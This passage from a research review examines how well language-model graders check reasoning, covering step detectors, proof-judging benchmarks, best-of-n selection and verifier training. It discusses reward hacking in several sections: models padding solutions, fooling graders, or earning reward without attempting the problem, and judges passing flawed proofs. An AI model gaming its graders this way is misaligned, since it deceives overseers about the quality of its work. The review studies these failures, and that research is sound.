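The longer a correct trace is, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag at least one of its steps. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags none of the steps in a correct 50-step trace is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so it would wrongly flag about 64% of such traces.

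| Correct steps in the trace | 0.1% false alarms per step | 2% per step | 6% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 17% | 43% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 456 | 37% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps, while QwQ-32B's AIME traces average 456 pieces. These pieces are smaller than proof steps, and many are plans or comments, so a well-designed detector would have fewer than 456 to judge. Even so, a false-alarm rate tolerable for a short proof could make a detector useless on a long trace.

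Tyen and colleagues also found that models were considerably less accurate on traces without mistakes when they checked each step separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole trace. They suggest that each extra check is another chance to report a mistake.

The calculation is too pessimistic if false alarms cluster. A detector that misreads one unusual notation might flag every step in the few traces that use it and no steps in the others. With a 2% false-alarm rate per step, it could wrongly flag as few as 2% of traces.

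GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify suggest that the clustering of false alarms affects how many correct solutions a detector rejects. If each correct step had an independent 6% chance of being wrongly flagged, GPT-5 would reject more than 40% of faultless nine-step solutions. Its published scores for whole solutions imply that it rejected at most 14%. Many of its false alarms were probably in solutions that contained an error, perhaps on a step next to the one the annotators had marked. This pattern may not hold for traces fifty times as long.

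Checking every step can still improve error detection. Pandit and colleagues asked 23 models directly for the first error, and also had them label every step and took the first one marked wrong. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. Overall, 12 models improved and 11 got worse.

### What "unverified" means

Valmeekam and colleagues call automated graders unverified, but whether that is right depends on what the grader is used for. A grader is unverified for a particular use if nobody has measured how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms on text similar in length to the text it will grade, from the same model and on the same subject.

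Hard2Verify measured how well GPT-5 grades short olympiad proofs by three models, so by this definition GPT-5 is no longer unverified for that task. It is still unverified as a grader of 400-step chemistry traces. It may be very good at grading them, but nobody can know until someone measures it.

All three conditions matter. In Tyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with the same prompting method correctly judged 91% of traces about tracking shuffled objects but only 10% of those about logical deduction. The Qwen detector's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3 on a more demanding set of proofs, with harder problems and stronger authors. GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in Claude Sonnet 4's, although the problems came from the same set.

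A published score can also overstate how well a process reward model will work in practice, because the score depends on the threshold below which a step's rating marks it as wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) follows VisualProcessBench's rules and picks the threshold that gives each detector its best F1 on labelled validation data. A user with no labelled data can't tune the threshold this way and may get worse results from the same detector.

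Testing a detector on long traces would take a lot of annotation. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Even at two minutes per piece of the trace, annotating an average QwQ-32B trace on an AIME problem would take 15 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly fails fewer than 3% of faultless traces, researchers would need to test it on about 100 such traces and see no false alarms. At 15 hours per trace, the annotation alone would take 1,500 hours.

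## Comparisons of language-model judges with expert graders on whole proofs

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole proof doesn't have to decide where each step begins or whether errors in later-abandoned reasoning matter. Experts have also graded thousands of model-written proofs, so researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the experts' grades.

### Near-human agreement on competition proofs

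The best results for model judges come from the Open Proof Corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 of its proofs, 36% of which human judges had marked correct, and had 13 models mark each one as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in a single attempt and on 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Two human judges agree on 90.4% of proofs, so the researchers conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do.

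The large reasoning models all scored above 80%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.6%. GPT-4.1 scored only 61.4%, less than the 64% a judge would have scored by giving every proof a failing grade without reading it.

Dekoninck and colleagues also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 of the human verdicts. With five votes, its score rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training helped much less on 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. With a single attempt, the trained model scored 75.0% and the untrained one 72.1%, a gain of 3 points compared with 13 on the original test. The model may have learned what these particular judges let pass in high-school competition proofs. Larger models also scored lower on the Putnam proofs, with GPT-5 falling to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.4% to 70.9%.

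The comparison with people needs some care because the 90.4% comes from all the proofs in the corpus that two people graded, not from the 292 test proofs. The labels also contain mistakes. If a single human judge errs on 5% of proofs, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, a perfect judge would score only about 95% against them.

GPT-5's true error rate therefore isn't simply the 9.2% of proofs on which it disagreed with the label. Call the share of proofs that both GPT-5 and the label get wrong *b*. If 5% of the labels are wrong, then

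GPT-5's error rate = 9.2% − 5% + 2*b*.

A score of 90.8% is compatible with different error rates for GPT-5, depending on how often it repeats the human judges' mistakes. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, *b* is tiny and GPT-5 errs on about 5% of proofs, as they do. If it repeats every human mistake, *b* is 5% and its error rate is 14.2%.

### How much a marking scheme helps

Competition markers usually give each proof a score from 0 to 7, which is harder than deciding whether it passes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model judges assign these scores. Their benchmark, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts scored the proofs.

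ProofGrader, the best judge in the study, is o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. It grades every proof five times and takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.926 points (the mean absolute error). It came within one point of the experts' score on 77.7% of proofs, while two experts grading the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

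The researchers also tested what happens without the reference solution or the marking scheme. These are the mean absolute errors for four of the six models they tried, with one attempt per proof:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
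| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the reference solution improved only o3's grading and made that of the other five models slightly worse. Without either, all the judges graded too generously, o3 by an average of 0.92 points and R1 by 2.58.

Reference solutions made even less difference on the Open Proof Corpus, where Dekoninck and colleagues found that they lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised o3's by 2.8. None of the changes was statistically significant. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a judge can fail a proof after finding one serious fault, but choosing between 1 and 4 points requires assessing how far the proof got towards a solution. Ma and colleagues found that o3 without any help overscored the worst proofs, those worth 0 to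 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points.

The marking scheme also gives the judge the experts' conventions for awarding points. For one problem, it awards 2 points for noticing that two polynomials must share a missing term, and allows at most 5 out of 7 if the proof of a later lemma is flawed. Another sensible scheme might divide the points differently, and a judge could not work out from mathematical skill alone which one the experts had used.

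Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 different schemes for the same problems. Its scores moved further from the experts', even when the new scheme came from the same model and prompt as the original. Part of the benefit in the table must therefore come from information about how the experts allocate points. That information helps a judge grade like a particular team, but it doesn't make the judge better at finding errors.

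Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which ProofGrader was often far off. They found that it gave too many points to proofs that followed the outline of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It gave too few when it penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, deducted points twice for one flaw, or required a justification for every small step.

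Mahinpei and colleagues found similar harshness in undergraduate homework grading. The model found real mistakes in the students' proofs, but it penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did and required more of the steps to be written out. Such a judge may be very good at finding errors and still agree poorly with human grades. Clearer rules on deductions could improve that agreement, but they wouldn't help a judge that misses the errors.

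### Lenient judges of university mathematics

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university courses rather than competitions. It contains 272 problems in ten subjects, at late undergraduate and early graduate level, and five models tried to prove each one. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and 67.7% of the proofs reached the passing score of 0.9.

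Seven models then judged the same proofs under two marking standards. The expert standard accepts steps that a specialist would find trivial and allows standard graduate-level theorems. The course standard imitates a university grader and penalises advanced theorems that the proof uses without deriving them. This is how the judges did with the course standard:

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Agreement with experts |
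|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |

All seven judges were far more likely to pass a flawed proof than to fail a sound one. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts 74.9% of the time, not much more than the 67.7% a judge would have reached by passing every proof. With the expert standard, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

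These figures probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The experts gave 0.9 for a small oversight and 0.75 for a small, isolated error, so some of the "flawed" proofs were nearly right. A judge could pass one by mistaking an error for an oversight. Gonzalez and colleagues had two experts grade each proof where possible but don't report how often the two agreed, so we can't tell how far the judges' 82% falls short of what a second expert would achieve.

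The judges' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, the average scores from Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were about 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that subject accept familiar steps that the judges mark down unless they are written out.

An average pass rate can hide such errors because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. With the expert standard, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, and Gonzalez and colleagues call this the best alignment. But it misjudged 21.1% of all the proofs, wrongly passing 12.8% and wrongly failing 8.3%.

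GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave a score of 0.25 or even 0.5 to a "proof" that contained only the problem and an error message, because the model meant to write it had timed out. Its explanation in one case was that the submission included the correct problem and formatting. The judges had to give a score before writing their reasons, so this explanation may not be why it gave that score. Scoring first may also have hurt the judges that don't reason before they reply, since they couldn't write out any analysis beforehand. Gonzalez and colleagues also examined some runs in which judges could write a critique, and found that the judges often identified a serious flaw but passed the proof anyway.

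### One proof, two standards

The choice of standard can decide whether a proof passes. One QEDBench problem concerns a network of *n* points in which any *n*/2 points have at least *n*/2 + *αn* neighbours, for some positive number *α*. The task is to prove that, for any list of sets that each contain at least (1 − *α*)*n* of the points, some path has its first point in the first set, its second in the second set, and so on.

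The natural proof keeps track of the points that such a path could have reached, and shows that there are always at least *n*/2 of them. This is true at the start because the first set has at least (1 − *α*)*n* points and *α* is at most 1/2. The problem doesn't state this limit on *α*, but it follows because no set can have more than *n* neighbours, so *n*/2 + *αn* can't exceed *n*.

Suppose an otherwise perfect proof assumes that *α* is at most 1/2 without saying why. Under the expert standard, failing to mention the limit is at worst a minor oversight, so the proof gets at least 0.9 and passes. Under the course standard, assuming the limit without noting where it comes from is a small mistake that gets a score of 0.75, so the proof fails.

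Switching standards hardly changed the judges' scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's average score for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.93 to 0.91. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges rely on their own standards for a good proof and largely override instructions to use a different one.

Gonzalez and colleagues have weak evidence for this. In the network problem, both standards require the same argument and differ only on details, so a judge that followed each perfectly might still change few scores. They also point out that the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' hardly changed, from 0.69 with the expert standard to 0.67 with the course standard. But the experts graded only with the expert standard, so a judge that followed the course standard should agree with them less.

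The QEDBench result is also consistent with the large effect of marking schemes on ProofBench. The biggest gains on ProofBench came from giving judges a marking scheme rather than none, whereas every judge on QEDBench had detailed instructions for each problem.

### When most of the proofs are wrong

How far we can trust a judge's approval depends on how many of the proofs it sees are correct. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of correct proofs and 90% of flawed ones, and we give it 1,000 proofs:

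| Correct proofs in the pool | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 360 | 324 | 64 | 84% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

When only 100 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge accepts as many flawed proofs as correct ones, so a proof it accepts has only a 50% chance of being correct. The judge is no more likely to accept any given flawed proof than before, but it now grades many more of them.

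People most want help with hard problems, where correct proofs are rare. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini solved almost 20% of the problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. At that rate, about 31% of the proofs our judge accepted would be flawed. Correct proofs may be far rarer among attempts at an open problem.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. With the expert standard, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs on QEDBench, and its overall pass rate implies it passed about 91% of the sound ones. If it kept those rates in a pool of 1,000 proofs, 100 of them correct, it would accept 91 correct proofs and 342 flawed ones. Its rates might well change, though, because the errors in such a pool could be more blatant or more subtle.

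Rejections are much more reliable in such a pool. The judge in the example would reject 820 proofs, only 10 of them correct. An expert could therefore skip most of the reading, as long as they still read the other 180 proofs and could accept losing a few correct ones.

### Errors that the author and the judge share

A language model may write a false step because its training makes the step seem plausible, and a judge with similar training may accept the step for the same reason. This risk seems greatest when the same model writes and judges the proof.

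Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs from a corpus that the models had helped write. Three of the models were least accurate on their own proofs, but Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, while o3 judged only 76.9% of them correctly. Because both models judged the same proofs, the difficulty of the proofs alone can't explain the gap.

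Dekoninck and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show whether o3 accepted its own flawed proofs or rejected its own correct ones.

Ma and colleagues do report the direction of the errors. This table shows how many points above or below the experts' score each judge's score was, on average. Every judge had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

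| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

All three judges overrated Gemini's proofs, so something about those proofs must have raised the scores. Gemini's 1.42 extra points for its own proofs therefore overstate how much it favours its own work. R1 overrated every model's proofs. If we subtract each judge's general leniency and the leniency all three shared towards each model's proofs, every judge still favours its own proofs, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 7. This includes o3, which gave its own proofs too few points. With three judges and 145 proofs per model, differences this small could partly be chance.

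Gonzalez and colleagues found even less favouritism. They estimated how much higher a judge scores proofs by models from its own family, after allowing for the experts' scores and the judge's usual strictness. The effect for Gemini was +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. For Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, it was close to zero or slightly negative.

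So judges don't seem to favour their own model family much. But a test for favouritism can't detect mistakes that all models share. If every judge accepts the same false step, none is favouring its own family, so the estimated effect is zero.

One algebra problem in QEDBench accidentally asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by inventing algebraic facts, such as the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. The experts noticed that the statement was false, but nearly every model judge gave these proofs a score of 0.9.

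Another problem was to prove that two properties together are equivalent to a network having only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total weight). This statement is also false. DeepSeek-V3 gave one solution 0.75, deducting points because it refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a judge penalizing a model for a correct answer. But DeepSeek-V3 also missed a real error. It praised the solution for showing that the second property alone is equivalent, while the expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's attempt called that same claim wrong and gave that attempt 0.25.

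Researchers sometimes try to avoid these problems by choosing a judge that isn't one of the models under test. For GTBench, their set of graph theory problems, Nader and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-5 so that GPT-5 wouldn't grade itself. They also gave GPT-4o the reference answers. On the undergraduate problems, its agreement with a human expert was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.52 and 0.64). On graduate-level proofs, the researchers report that it disagreed systematically with the experts, particularly when a proof was long-winded or nearly complete.

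GPT-4o may share some blind spots with GPT-5, since both come from the same company. It was also the weakest of the six judges that Ma and colleagues tested. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, its scores differed from the experts' by about 2.2 points. A stronger judge from another company would probably have reduced both problems.

### What extra votes add

Asking several judges could reduce errors. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of correct proofs and reject 90% of flawed ones, and the pool again contains 100 correct proofs and 900 flawed ones. We could accept a proof if at least two judges pass it, or only if all three do.

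The last column of this table assumes that half of the errors each judge misses are ones that all three miss, and that the judges otherwise err independently.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted, independent errors | Flawed proofs accepted, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| At least two of three | 97 | 25 | 52 |
| All three | 73 | 1 | 45 |

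If errors are independent, requiring all three votes eliminates almost all flawed proofs but loses about a quarter of the correct ones, while requiring a majority keeps nearly all the correct proofs but lets 25 flawed ones through. The unanimous rule suits someone about to publish a result, while the majority rule suits someone looking for promising ideas.

When the judges share errors, the unanimous rule still rejects 27 correct proofs, but it accepts 45 flawed ones instead of 1. If more judges who miss the same flaws were added, the rule would reject more correct proofs and could not reduce the 45 flawed proofs it accepts.

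When Dekoninck and colleagues took the majority of five GPT-5 votes instead of a single vote, agreement with the human labels rose from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the five votes had erred independently, and if 5% of the labels were wrong, agreement should have reached almost 95%. GPT-5 must have made many of the same mistakes each time, or the same ones as the people who wrote the labels.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result with o3. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 1.27 points for a typical single attempt. Averaging five attempts reduced this only to 1.17, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.57 if the attempts' errors had been independent. Some of the remaining error may have come from mistakes in the experts' scores, which averaging more attempts cannot remove.

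Judges from different companies should make more varied mistakes than one model asked five times, and Gonzalez and colleagues sensibly recommend combining several models. But the algebra problem shows that different model families can also fail together, so multiplying the members' error rates doesn't give a panel's error rate. To measure it, researchers have to give the whole panel proofs with known flaws and count how many every judge accepts.

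## What happens when a grader selects or trains the model

A grader that is nearly always right can still lead researchers to choose a bad solution. When they use it to choose among many solutions, they take the one with the highest score, which may be very good or just overrated. The more solutions there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of proof for some problem. 20% are nearly complete and deserve 6 points out of 7, 78% get partway and deserve 3, and 2% are impressive-sounding nonsense and deserve 1. The grader scores the first two kinds exactly right but gives the nonsense 7. Its scores are off by only 0.12 points on average. This is what happens when it chooses from different numbers of proofs:

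| Proofs to choose from | Score the grader gives its choice | Score its choice deserves | Score a perfect grader's choice deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Letting the grader choose from 4 or 16 proofs is clearly better than taking the first one. With 64 proofs, there is a 73% chance that at least one is nonsense. The grader's choice is then worse on average than a proof picked at random, even though the scores of the chosen proofs keep rising as the grader gets more proofs to choose from.

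Training can make this worse because it changes what the model writes, while selection only picks from what the model already writes. If the model is rewarded for high scores, the share of nonsense could grow from 2%, because nonsense scores higher than a nearly complete proof. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some judges have given credit to text containing no reasoning, so a model might learn to earn rewards without attempting the problem.

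### Choosing the best of several proofs

To test selection, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464 proofs out of 7. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62. The simple judge did badly partly because it couldn't distinguish a 5-point proof from a 7-point one.

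The 4.62 average is probably a little too high, because the same expert scores were used to choose the proofs and to measure them. If the experts overrated one of the 16 proofs, they were more likely to choose it, and its inflated score then counted towards the average. The gap between ProofGrader and human choice may therefore be even smaller than it appears.

But ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem. Without them, o3 chose significantly worse proofs, and nobody has a reference solution for an unsolved problem. Sixteen candidates may also be too few to reveal rare but serious overrating. Some other methods Ma and colleagues tried, which selected proofs by comparing them in pairs, already showed signs of getting worse as the number of candidates grew.

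Dekoninck and colleagues tested selection by having o4-mini both write and judge proofs. It wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems, and 26% were correct. When it chose a proof by marking each one right or wrong, or by scoring each from 0 to 7, about 36% of its choices were correct. With either method, choosing from more than about five proofs per problem brought no further improvement.

Ranking the proofs did better. In the best version, o4-mini compared proofs in pairs over several rounds, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results to estimate each proof's strength *s*. In this model, proof *i* beats proof *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The proof with the highest estimated strength was correct for 47% of the problems. A knockout tournament used less compute but did about 3 percentage points worse. On a larger set of 134 problems, the best ranking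 method raised the share of correct proofs by 17 percentage points.

A grader can be useful without being very accurate. Although o4-mini misjudged about one proof in six on the corpus's main test, it nearly doubled its success rate by choosing among its own proofs.

The two studies differ on whether comparing proofs works better than scoring them. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader's scores beat both kinds of tournament they tried. The marking scheme may explain this, because a judge without one may find it easier to pick the better of two proofs than to score either.

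### Why DeepSeek-R1 was trained without step grades

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains why the company did not use process reward models to train the model on reasoning tasks. It instead used simple rules to check the final answer and the format of the output.

The training method shows why a grader's mistakes matter so much. For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, 16 in this case, and each gets a reward *r*. The method then calculates each output's advantage,

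*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely in future. If 4 of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the 4 have an advantage of 1.73 each. If only one earns a reward, its advantage is 3.87. On a very hard problem, the only output that earns a reward might be one that fooled the grader, and the model would then learn strongly from the grader's mistake.

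*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for avoiding process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. The paper also claims that using such a model in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model to prevent this takes additional training resources.

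The first two reasons are problems for anyone who grades a trace step by step. The third is too strongly worded. The passage gives no measurements and says that DeepSeek's failure does not prove the approach can't work. It also says that process reward models are good at reranking a model's best responses and can help guide a search.

DeepSeek used reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless in general conversation. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This suggests that training against an imperfect grader can be safe for a limited number of steps.

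Reward hacking may also depend on how the step scores are combined. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) attribute it mainly to the usual practice of adding up the rewards for later steps. For example, a solution with nine harmless steps scoring 0.9 each and one false step scoring 0.1 totals 8.2. A sound four-step solution scoring 0.9 per step totals only 3.6, so the model learns to pad its work. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead, which is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.9 for the second. This removes the incentive to pad, but it doesn't help if the grader also gives the false step 0.9.

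Researchers are still working on step rewards. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a method that gives partial credit for the sound opening part of a solution. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) calls reward hacking "a major concern" when reward models are used in training.

### Training a verifier and checking its complaints

Rewarding the final answer doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, because there may be no final answer to check. Ten months after R1, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described a DeepSeek model that was trained with a model grader after all. The grader, called a verifier, judges whole proofs instead of single steps.

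A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier was then trained to list a proof's faults and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, provided it used the right format.

Under this reward, the verifier gets full marks for giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if it invents the faults it reports. The experts therefore also scored some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers used these scores to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

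The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier that had supplied the reward also measured this improvement. The verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, even when they are wrong, so the 0.96 is weak evidence that the faults it reports are real.

Next, the researchers trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as part of the reward. The model also had to analyse and score its own proof. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-analysis for 24%. If the meta-verification score for the self-analysis is perfect, the rewards are:

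| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for saying so than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. But if the verifier misses the flaw and the model says the proof is correct, the model still gets the full reward.

As the model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. At first, people labelled these with the help of the verifier's analyses. For the last two rounds of training, the researchers automated the labelling:

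1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and decides by majority whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has found a real fault, the proof is labelled correct.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

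Repeating the analysis helps with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of finding a fault on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If it can never detect the fault, the proof is labelled correct and the verifier learns to accept more proofs like it. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement between the automatic labels and experts, but they give no figure.

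The best evidence that the method works is the marks experts gave the finished proofs. The model kept a pool of proofs for each problem and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 of its checks or it ran out of rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. If the model had mainly learned to fool its verifier, the experts would have rejected many of these proofs.

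Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, with one attempt per proof. That comparison is much less convincing because their own verifier graded the proofs, and only their model had been trained to score well with that verifier.

### Successors in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained in a similar way. A meta-verifier rewards it for analyses that agree with those of experts. The system accepts a proof only if the verifier accepts it in all eight attempts. This system outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out test set.

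Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a reward design that largely followed DeepSeek's but dropped the reward for self-analysis. They entered a system of three versions of the model in the 2026 IMO. For each problem, the system wrote up to 384 proofs in the first round. If none passed all 16 checks, it revised the most promising ones.

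Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The official graders gave full marks for four problems and one point each for problems 3 and 6, so the whole difference came from those two. If the models also gave full marks for the other four, they must have given these two proofs about four points in total instead of two.

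Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share. Selection probably contributed too, because the system searched hundreds of proofs for the ones its graders scored highest. The error was only two points out of 42, but all of it was on problems the system had failed to solve, where the models' scores were about twice as high as they should have been.

The verifier's ratings could still reflect progress. After more than eight hours of searching, well past the contest's time limit, the system found a new proof for problem 6. The verifier did not accept it but rated it higher than the one submitted. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 out of 7.

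### Better answers with worse reasoning

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces, which is called distillation. They may keep only the traces that reach the correct answer, which makes the answer key the grader. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how distillation affects the steps in medical reasoning.

Qwen3-8B was tested on 1,273 medical exam questions before and after training on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to other questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, or from 74.7% to 84.4% when it took a majority vote over 64 attempts. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged the steps in one reasoning trace per question. The share of steps it marked wrong rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% afterwards.

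The traces also got worse when the answer was right. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of steps marked wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Keeping only traces with correct answers would therefore not have solved the problem. The number of errors per trace rose less, from about 1.8 to 2.3, because the distilled model wrote fewer steps.

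These figures depend on Kimi-K2.6, which saw the question, the correct answer and a single step. The researchers told it to ignore the tone and mark only factual errors, and they left out the roughly 9% of steps it was unsure about. They checked its verdicts in several ways:

- They hid the correct answer from Kimi-K2.6 on 500 questions. The share of steps marked wrong still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%.
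- They had the steps rewritten so that each version of the model's work took on the other's style. The gap did not shrink.
- Two smaller models also marked more steps wrong after distillation, but they declined to judge more than half of the steps and agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.43). If all the steps they skipped were correct, the increase would almost disappear, at 1.6 points for one and 0.25 for the other.
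- A clinical expert judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rate was 27.4% before distillation and 40.7% after it.

The expert's verdicts are the most important check because they don't come from a language model. They support the direction of the change, but one expert judged only 150 steps, so the 13-point difference could well be due to chance. The verdicts also suggest that Kimi-K2.6 is too strict. It marked 17.3% of the larger model's steps wrong, while the estimate from the expert's verdicts was 2.4%.

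I think the steps probably got worse, since the increase remained after changes to what Kimi-K2.6 saw and the expert found the same order. The exact size of the increase is much less certain. Jiang and colleagues say that the percentages are not reliable estimates of how many steps are false.

Distillation doesn't always have this effect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the share of steps marked wrong fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, improved both its answers and its steps on the medical questions. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer is weak evidence of whether a long explanation is right, and when the small model is good enough to imitate an expert's style but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right.

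## Experiments in domains where every step can be checked by program

Jiang and colleagues had to rely on Kimi-K2.6 and one clinical expert to identify false medical steps. Other researchers avoid graders by training a model to write traces in a small artificial code instead of ordinary language. Each line of the code has one fixed meaning, so a program can check it. The researchers can then count how often a correct answer follows a faulty trace without anyone having to interpret the text.

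Valmeekam and colleagues, who had complained that neither people nor unverified models could reliably grade natural-language traces, did this with mazes.

### A search that a program can replay

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The model has to give a legal route from a start cell to a goal cell. Before the route, it writes a record of a search in the style of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

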